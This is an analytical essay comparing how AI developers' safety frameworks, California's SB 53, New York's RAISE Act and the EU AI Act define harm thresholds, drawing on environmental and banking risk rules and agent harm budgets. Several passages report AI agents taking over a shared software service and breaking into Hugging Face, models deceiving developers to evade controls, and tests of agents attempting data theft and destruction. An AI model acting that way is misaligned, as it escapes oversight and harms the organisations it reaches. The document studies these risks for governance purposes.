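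The framework's test for misuse is whether a model's help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is closer to expected harm than a rule based only on the worst outcome, because a small increase in the probability of a disaster can count. But the harm must still be severe in scale. Suppose one model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%, while another leads to four more attacks a year that each kill five. Both add 20 expected deaths a year, but only the first clearly involves harm at severe scale.

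Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in 2025, the same year OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Both companies were looking at similar models and research, which shows how much a framework's coverage depends on the developer's criteria for including a risk.

### Where the numbers come from

The best-documented numerical thresholds are in OpenAI's tests for biological risk, which mostly compare a model with human experts. The usual threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score, which is higher than the scores of about 80% of the experts. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

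| Test for the High level | Experts compared | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 19 scientists | 54% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 scientists | 36% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Without counting refusals, its score on the third test would have been 63%, well below the threshold. The small samples also matter, because with 12 experts the 80th percentile depends on how the best two or three happened to do.

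For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. OpenAI says three of the thresholds were difficult to set. It based these three on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. It calls them preliminary and expects to change them.

Comparing a model with experts gives a clear threshold that others can check, but it does not show how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model crosses it. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is a bottleneck for novices who want to make a weapon. If the real bottleneck is getting materials, a model could pass every test and add little risk. A model could also add a lot of risk while still scoring below the experts, if novices need only a little help.

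The thresholds for faster AI research seem even more like matters of judgement.

| Developer | Speed-up that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times, sustained for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic | Two times | The fastest extended progress without much help from AI |
| Google DeepMind | About two times | 2020 to 2024 |

If a generation of models normally took 20 weeks to develop, it would have to take only four to meet OpenAI's threshold, while a doubling of speed would cut it to ten. OpenAI also has a lower High threshold and another route to Critical, an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic worry about the same feedback loop and have chosen to act at quite different points. Each gives a qualitative reason, such as the danger that oversight will fall behind, but neither derives its number from an estimate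 of how much acceleration its oversight could handle.

Companies also borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards follow Anthropic's example. Borrowing can spread good practice, but it also makes agreement between companies weaker evidence that their criteria are sound, because companies that copy the same criteria may all miss the same harms.

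What developers can measure has also shaped their thresholds. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power reached a dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It changed the policy to reflect this, although the danger the buffer was meant to guard against remained.

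### The missing risk tolerance

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. One of the most commonly missing elements was a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated probability of a given harm that the company will accept. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework and reflect what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do.

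Simeon Campos, one of the researchers and the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, had made a similar criticism in 2023. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* argued that the thresholds were too loosely specified and that companies did not quantify the risks. Without a number, two companies can both claim to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk when one accepts a 1-in-100 chance of disaster and the other a 1-in-a-million chance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. It also raises the concern that the cybersecurity thresholds are poorly chosen, but welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company.

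Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks developers for a strong argument that a system is safe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge the arguments.

Early estimates of nuclear accident probabilities were nearly useless, so an AI company that published a precise figure today might create false confidence. But estimating the probability that a reactor would fail to shut down did reveal how far the Atomic Energy Commission's staff and the reactor vendors disagreed. An AI company could get some of that benefit by stating the level of risk it would tolerate and giving a wide range for its estimate of the actual risk. If the range extended well above the level it would tolerate, the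 company would have to explain why it was going ahead.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. This criticism applies even if every individual change was reasonable. A threshold is most useful when crossing it places a heavy burden on the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise it.

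*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on what such policies were meant to achieve, replies that their value never relied on commitments being ironclad. Safeguards that companies widely practise or support can influence policy, and might become a minimum for regulation. That is a benefit, but it does not help anyone predict what Anthropic will do when the next threshold becomes inconvenient. The requirement to publish Risk Reports helps somewhat, because outsiders can see the company's reasoning and compare it with what happens later. Review by an outside expert is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers would need to assess the risk.

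In response to the complaint that their thresholds miss smaller harms, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and OpenAI points to its wider safety measures. This is a fair defence against the charge that they ignore such harms, because Anthropic co-wrote the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, and OpenAI reduced bad responses in mental-health conversations though no severe-harm threshold required it.

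A capability threshold is useful because reaching it obliges the company to act. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Responsible Scaling Policy specifies a total of smaller harms that would also oblige the company to act. If the number of users who regretted messages Claude had written for them rose from 18,000 a day to 180,000, Anthropic might well respond, but its scaling policy wouldn't require it to.

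## How laws define the harm that counts

A law could require developers to act on the total of many small harms only if its definition of harm allows those harms to be added together. When a law counts only the harm from a single event, developers have no legal duty to look for harm that builds up over many events, and regulators receive no reports about it.

### California's single-incident test

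California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law sets no safety standard for models, so the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines most of what a developer must examine and disclose.

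The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of a certain kind. The harm must meet three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.
- It arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escapes the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

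These limits are far lower than the thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework. But "foreseeable" and "material" have no stated probability, so developers still decide which outcomes are too unlikely to count, as Premise 2 allows.

The phrase "arising from a single incident" must apply to the deaths as well as the property damage, though its position straight after the property damage could suggest otherwise. The list of conduct is attached to the same phrase, so if the phrase covered only property damage, any 51 deaths would count, whatever the model had done, which can't be what the legislature meant.

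### The same harm in three million pieces

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion from a bank in one attack. SB 53 classifies a foreseeable risk of this as a catastrophic risk. Now suppose the same agent tricks 3 million people out of $400 each over a year. The crime and the total are the same, but no single theft exceeds $400.

| Harm | Large enough in total? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Covered? |
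|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft of $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 million thefts of $400 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| One flaw makes 30,000 agents delete data by accident, costing $50,000 each | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in separate conversations | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the single-incident test separates the first two cases. The last two would probably stay outside the law even without that test, because the list of conduct covers weapons, crimes and loss of control, but not ordinary malfunctions or bad advice. Losses in share value don't count as property damage, so the law would also exclude most of the cost if trading agents crashed a stock market.

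SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that 3 million thefts by one agent are a single incident, but the bill's history makes that argument harder. In July 2025, the definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). A year-long fraud easily fits "scheme". The legislature then removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court might infer that it meant to exclude such cases. It also lowered the number of victims required from more than 100 to more than 50. Together, these changes made the definition broader for sudden disasters and narrower for drawn-out ones.

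In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed how lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including by tightening definitions. The committee's analysis also describes risks from widespread reliance on AI, such as single points of failure and disruption of the labour market. Lawmakers therefore had a description of these harms when they passed a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves most of them out. Routine updates are unlikely to widen that definition, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of covered models and developers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

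### What California did not hear about in July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face was the law's first big test. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that three of them did not apply to the intrusion. Two require death or bodily injury, and the third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI thinks the intrusion might have met parts of this definition but doubts that it met all of them. The last condition also depends on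 the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the single-incident test. In the July draft, deception outside a test designed to elicit it was enough by itself.

A reporting rule is most useful for near misses, and SB 53 excludes most of them. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. On 18 November, he announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wider reporting would help with cases like Hugging Face, but it would not reveal the 3 million thefts unless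 the state also asked for totals.

### New York's two definitions

New York passed a law without the single-incident test and later replaced that law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction or a serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. It did not have to come from one event, so the 3 million thefts would probably have counted.

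Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, largely to match California's language. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition almost word for word. Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

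| Text | Victims | Damage | Can separate events add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Yes, including a "series of cyberattacks" |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Yes, within one scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No |
| RAISE as first enacted | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Probably, since nothing rules it out |
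| RAISE as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No |

The wording for SB 1047 comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). That bill and the first RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended RAISE Act drops the ban and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is much shorter than California's 15 days.

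The first version of RAISE also defined incidents more broadly. Developers would have had to report a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If OpenAI had recognised the takeover of its shared software service on 5 July as such evidence, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It is doubtful that OpenAI would have done so, because it resumed the tests, but the rule would at least have made someone consider whether the takeover had to be reported.

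### The EU's tiers by use

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, which include safety components of regulated products and uses in eight listed areas, among them hiring, education and policing. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most remaining systems carry few or no duties.

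The Act classifies individual systems by their intended purpose, and the scale of use barely affects a system's tier. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk whether it ranks 20 people or 2 million. Scale matters more when the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list. The Commission must then consider how widely people use such systems and how many people they could harm.

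The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that these tiers are not really based on risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but it relies on lists instead of assessing either. Ebers objects that the categories are broad and fixed in advance, rest on little empirical evidence and take too little account of benefits. A harmless hiring tool can face heavy duties, while a dangerous use that nobody thought to list avoids them.

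This criticism is largely right, although the Act partly addresses it by exempting some listed systems that only do narrow preparatory tasks. The lists are also practical because a company can usually find out which duties apply before it builds anything, whereas a case-by-case estimate of risk would depend on numbers it probably doesn't have.

The Act takes accumulation into account directly in one provision, its ban on AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The preamble includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" among those harms. A chatbot that is merely too sympathetic would probably not meet the ban's other conditions.

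### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act treats general-purpose models separately and gives scale much more weight. A "systemic risk" must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the many products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

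This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a provider could have to assess the risk of 3 million small thefts. It is less clear whether the 60 suicides would count. The definition covers harm to public health, but only if the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, and a much weaker chatbot can also give a vulnerable person terrible advice.

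The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and must consider whether each one grows with the model's reach and whether it could set off other risks or chain reactions.

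For each risk they identify, signatories define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They then judge each risk and the overall risk from the model, and may go ahead only if all are acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four named ones, a signatory can use other criteria. That option avoids a weakness of OpenAI's framework, which can exclude a harm because nobody can measure it well.

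Judging the overall risk partly addresses the failure of Premise 4, at least for one model. But the Code lets providers choose how much risk they accept. It also lets them define the tiers by capability alone, regardless of how many people use the model, even though they must consider the model's reach when looking for risks.

A broad definition can also fail because companies don't know when it applies. The Act requires providers of these models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its general definition includes the death of one person, a much lower threshold than California's. Yet LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the breach in Australia. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the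 reason.

### How environmental law counted small effects together

American environmental law has covered the combined effect of small harms for nearly 50 years. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 defined a "cumulative impact" as the effect of a project when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carries them out. Under these regulations, such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time.

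The regulations also barred agencies from making a project look insignificant by "breaking it down into small component parts". In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. A federal appeals court ordered it to study the road and the sales together. An AI developer that assesses an agent's permissions one at a time does much the same as the Forest Service did.

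The Federal Aviation Administration approved a new airport near Zion National Park in Utah after finding that it would add little noise beyond what the existing airport caused. In *Grand Canyon Trust v. FAA* (2002), an appeals court held that the agency had to consider the total noise in the park, including from other flights. A small increase can matter more when there is already a lot of noise, just as another disruption matters more to a society that is struggling to recover from earlier ones.

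Critics usually complain that such reviews are slow and have no natural end. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that full environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average, and that final versions averaged 661 pages. These figures cover the whole review, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from cumulative effects. Fewer than 1% of federal decisions need a full statement. But the complaint that reviews have no natural end is reasonable. In 2008 an appeals court told the government to analyse how its fuel-economy standards for light trucks would add to climate change. Almost every human activity adds to climate change, so an agency has no obvious place to stop.

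The federal government has largely abandoned the rule. The Council removed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020, restored it in 2022, and in February 2025 moved to rescind all its regulations under the Act. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The review ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court had faulted its limited analysis of the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. The majority held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable decision about how far its review should extend.

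Three of the eight justices relied on a narrower ground, that the agency had no legal power to reject the railway because of what other people would do with the oil. That reasoning would protect an AI developer from liability for its competitors' models. It would not excuse the developer in the theft example, whose own agent commits all 3 million thefts and who could stop it. The retreat is also limited to federal law. California's environmental rules still require agencies to consider cumulative impacts, including effects that "compound or increase" others. The state therefore already requires this analysis for a housing project, but not for a frontier model.

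### What a single-incident test gains

Lawmakers still have good reasons to require that the harm come from a single incident, and one is that such harm is easier to prove. A theft of $1.2 billion from one bank leaves a date, a victim and a trail of logs. To show that a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides among hundreds of millions of users, investigators would need to establish what would have happened to each person without the chatbot.

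Requiring a single event also makes clear when a developer's duty begins. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. If small thefts were added together, the agent would reach $1 billion with its 2.5 millionth theft, ten months into the year, and nobody would notice unless they were already keeping a tally.

Finally, the test keeps the law's scope narrow. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and contributes to one serious injury a year for every 10 million of them, or 100 a year in total. Without the other conditions, every very popular chatbot would permanently exceed the limit of 50, and the category would no longer help a regulator decide which models need attention first.

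A narrow scope probably helped SB 53 to pass after the governor had vetoed SB 1047. Supporters present disclosure as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as a way to build the evidence for future rules, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. Illinois had passed a similar law by then. But a narrow definition of harm works against the aim of collecting evidence, because a state that asks only about single incidents will have little evidence about other kinds of harm when it writes the next law. A broader definition is also less risky in a disclosure law than in one that can block a release, because a wrong classification leads to an extra report rather than a ban.

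California's criminal law offers a middle course. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), a woman had obtained a series of welfare payments by deception, each too small to count as grand theft. The state's Supreme Court held that a prosecutor could add them together if they came from one intention and one plan. Requiring a common cause limits which harms can be added together and gives investigators one thing to prove. The July draft of SB 53 would have worked similarly. It would probably have covered the 3 million thefts as one scheme, without counting every unrelated injury to a chatbot's users.

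## Other ways to set tiers, compared on the same examples

A company that wants to count harms the law leaves out could score its AI systems by the worst possible outcome, the expected harm, or the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases) instead of the realistic worst outcome. It could also set a budget for the total harm that an agent or a whole fleet may do, and stop the agents when they use it up.

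The table applies the four scoring rules to the refund and payments agents, the 10,000 deployments and two new agents. Each new agent loses more than $10,000 in 1% of months. One has exponentially distributed losses, and the other has Pareto-distributed losses with α = 1.1, which have a much heavier tail.

| | Realistic worst outcome | Worst possible outcome | Expected harm | Expected shortfall |
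|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | $40 | $80 million | $400,000 | $411,000 |
| Payments agent | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250 | $25,000 |
| Deployments, independent failures | $50,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | $222,000 |
| Deployments, one shared flaw | $50,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Exponential agent | $10,000 | No limit | $2,170 | $12,200 |
| Pareto agent | $10,000 | No limit | $1,670 | $110,000 |

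The first column scores each refund case or deployment separately, with a cut-off of 1% for the two new agents and 1 in 100,000 for the rest. The other columns cover a whole month. Expected shortfall is the average over the worst 1% of months.

The realistic worst outcome is the easiest score to produce, but it doesn't account for the refund agent's volume and cannot distinguish between the two kinds of deployment or between the two new agents. A stricter cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would distinguish between the new agents, at $25,000 and $5.3 million. But to calculate those figures, the company would have to know the distribution of its losses far beyond anything it has seen, so the score would no longer be easy to produce.

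### Worst possible outcome

Under this rule nobody can exclude a disaster by calling it unlikely, but very different risks get the same score. All 10,000 deployments could fail in the same month, so the score is $500 million whether or not they share a flaw. If their failures are independent, the chance of all of them failing in the same month is about 1 in 10^40,000. The refund agent could in theory get every case wrong, which puts it in Tier 3, above the payments agent. Most capable agents would also be in Tier 3.

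The rule works much better when an agent's permissions set a low limit, such as an account that holds only $5,000.

### Expected harm

Expected harm accounts for how often an agent acts, but in the table it is $50,000 a month for the deployments whether they fail separately or together. It also ranks the exponential agent as more harmful than the Pareto agent, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about ruin. If a small firm could survive losing at most $50,000 in a month, the Pareto agent would exceed that limit about once in 49 years on average, and the exponential agent practically never would.

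Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to build thresholds for all frontier developers from expected harm. For each type of cyberattack they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × share that succeed × harm per success

For phishing and stolen accounts, they start with 80 million attempts a year, each costing $10,000 if it succeeds. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts if anyone could use it through a public interface, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. That gives $19.2 billion of extra harm a year. The total across ten types of attack is $67.9 billion.

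About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, and most of the incidents are small. California's single-incident test would therefore miss most of the harm in the estimate. Anterola and colleagues compare their total with the law's $1 billion figure, but only as a rough guide to scale.

They acknowledge that the estimate is very uncertain. It depends on a figure of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that figure alone moves the result between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. They divided the $500 billion among the types of attack using their own judgement. They have two estimates of how often a model would succeed in taking over a company's network, 60% and 8.4%, and use the higher one. With the lower one, the total would fall to about $52 billion.

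The total excludes the benefits of AI for defenders, which would lower it and could be large against common crimes like phishing. It also excludes any improvement in the attempts criminals already make, which would raise it. If the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts rose from 10% to 12%, the harm would grow by another $16 billion.

Despite most of this uncertainty, the estimated harm from public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion mark, even with the lowest estimate of total cybercrime. If the developer admitted only vetted customers, the central estimate would be $0.32 billion, but this depends on guesses about how well vetting works, and Anterola and colleagues do not treat it as settled.

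Their lowest threshold is a capability test rather than the dollar figure. A model needs stricter safeguards once it can complete, even occasionally, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Expected harm explains why the threshold matters, but evaluators would use the test to decide whether a model has crossed it.

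Anterola and colleagues set no threshold for biological weapons because they have no data for any of the three numbers. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that their frequency is close to zero. Nobody has observed how often a whole attempt succeeds, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can offer estimates, but they have no record of past attacks to check them against. Expected harm may therefore be hardest to use for the most severe risks in developers' frameworks.

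They also stop using expected harm for AI that speeds up AI research, and propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. This makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds more similar than they first appear. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double the normal rate, which is Anthropic's threshold, also produces 12 extra months. The two match only if both companies measure from the same baseline and OpenAI's "several months" means three.

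### Oxford's work on standard tiers

*Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), defines tiers by expected harm and recommends that developers specify in advance which safeguards each tier requires. It came out of an effort by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which gathered experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work towards a common standard.

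Its example is a grid of likelihood and severity. A 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance unacceptable, while an 85% chance of fairly minor harm could also be acceptable. A grid is more flexible than a single total for expected harm because a company that fears ruin can put severe outcomes in a higher tier than their probability alone would justify.

The memo recommends numbers where the evidence supports them, and describes cybersecurity as a good candidate because organisations already record many attacks. Where the evidence doesn't support numbers, it recommends a set of representative scenarios. A full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions of the harm define lower ones. If scenarios are also impractical, the memo recommends that developers use capability thresholds.

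Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer at each boundary, with a larger one where measurement is poor or the harm is more severe. For example, if estimates could be wrong by a factor of seven, a company might treat anything above about $1.4 million as Tier 3, which starts at $10 million. This protects against underestimates, but many agents would get stricter controls than they need.

Once a system is in a tier, the developer could choose any mix of safeguards that brings the risk down to an acceptable level, or a regulator could require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Letting the developer choose encourages cheaper safeguards, but only works if someone can measure how much each one reduces the risk. Caputo and colleagues think requiring particular safeguards may be better while the science of measuring this is immature and if regulators do not trust companies to balance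 cost against risk.

They also expect standard tiers to make it easier to add up the risks from all developers.

### Why bank regulators adopted expected shortfall

Bank regulators once relied on *value at risk*, a measure much like the realistic worst outcome. It is the loss that a bank has a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. From 1996, banks could use it to calculate how much capital they needed to cover trading losses.

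The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found in its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) that value at risk "fundamentally ignored" losses with a probability below 1%. Banks therefore had an incentive to take risks that looked small in normal conditions but could be very costly in a crisis.

Suppose a trader sells insurance that has a 0.9% chance of costing the bank $100 million. Value at risk at 1% is zero, and it stays zero if the possible loss rises to $1 billion. Expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases rises from $36 million to $360 million. A team that deploys AI agents could likewise be tempted to get a lower tier by choosing a design that fails slightly less often than the cut-off, even if its failures are far larger.

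After heavy trading losses in the crisis of 2007–09, regulators added a second value-at-risk requirement based on stressed markets, but it also ignored the size of losses beyond its cutoff. The committee proposed expected shortfall in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), and in a second version (2013) set it as the average of the worst 2.5% of losses. By this measure, the exponential agent scores $10,200, close to its old score of $10,000, while the Pareto agent scores $47,800.

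Expected shortfall also separates the two kinds of deployment, at $222,000 and $5 million. But it averages very rare losses with milder ones. The shared flaw could cost $500 million, yet it stays in Tier 2 because 99 of every 100 months in the worst 1% contain no failure. The payments agent scores $25,000, which puts it in Tier 1. If the company uses the worst 1% of years instead of months, nearly all of them contain one payment loss, so the score rises to about $250,000 and the agent moves to Tier 2. The choice of period and percentage can therefore change a tier even when the risk stays the same.

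### How hard expected shortfall is to estimate

To calculate expected shortfall, an assessor must know how large losses become beyond the cut-off, where there is least evidence. The Pareto agent's expected shortfall is $110,000 if α is 1.1, $60,000 if α is 1.2, and infinite if α is 1, although the 1% cut-off is $10,000 in all three cases. Even 1,000 months of records would contain only about ten losses from the worst 1%, and their average would typically be around a third of the true expected shortfall.

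The Basel Committee dealt with thin data by restricting banks' use of models. Banks may include a market price or rate in their expected-shortfall model only if they have enough real observations of it, and one way to qualify is to have at least 100 in a year. For other prices and rates, they use a stress test, which estimates their losses under a severe scenario. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide that much data, so under a similar standard an AI company would also have to assess its worst risks by scenario.

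Expected shortfall estimates are also difficult to check afterwards. With value at risk, a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the limit. At the 1% level, a bank should have two or three such days in 250 trading days. To check an expected shortfall, the supervisor must judge the average size of a few losses, and one very large loss can dominate the result. Risk.net's *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reports the mathematician Paul Embrechts's objection that regulators could not properly test expected shortfall this way. The same outlet's *In-depth introduction* describes a plan to keep value at risk for such tests and suggests that specialists might find a solution, so the objection may not be decisive.

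Banks can use a formula with risk weights set by regulators instead of their own models, and many seem to prefer it. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal chose the formula. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reports that temporary relief from the rules did little to encourage the use of models in Europe. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reports that risk managers expect further reform to increase model use only slightly. The banks' reluctance may have more to do with the approval process than with expected shortfall itself. Still, if large banks with daily price data find the modelling hard to justify, most companies that deploy AI agents probably will too.

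### Budgets that shrink as agents act

A budget limits harm directly by reducing what an agent may still do each time it acts, whereas the other rules estimate harm and then assign controls. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a scheme in which software outside the AI model keeps the running total, so the model cannot change it.

The company first gives each resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of the score reflects how many people or systems an action could affect, 40% how hard it would be to reverse, and 20% how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, and a production database 0.88.

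Suppose an agent starts a session with an allowance of 1.0. If it edits a team document, it has 0.60 left and can no longer access the production database. If it then passes part of the job to a second agent, that agent inherits the 0.40 already used. By default, the second agent's total allowance is also 30% lower, at 0.70, so it has only 0.30 left to use. Muruaga proves that the set of resources agents can reach cannot grow as they pass work down a chain. If several agents work in parallel, the company also has to make sure they share one running total.

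The scheme needs no probabilities, but someone still has to judge severity. Muruaga bases the allowance on the organisation's own business-impact analysis, which assesses how much damage the organisation would suffer if a task went wrong. Such an analysis may overlook harm to outsiders. The people who set the allowance may also want the agent to get more done, so the decision should involve someone who does not benefit from a generous limit.

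The scores can understate differences in harm. Seven calendar edits use 0.98 of the budget, which is more than a single action on the production database uses, although the database action could do far more damage. For the budget to track harm, a company would need a scale on which a database action could score thousands of times as high as a calendar edit.

Muruaga tested the whole scheme, which includes five other checks, on agents forced to attempt harmful actions. Successful data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero, and destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. Rules against dangerous combinations of actions and limits on straying from the task accounted for most of these reductions, so the results are not strong evidence for the budget alone. The share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could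 approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

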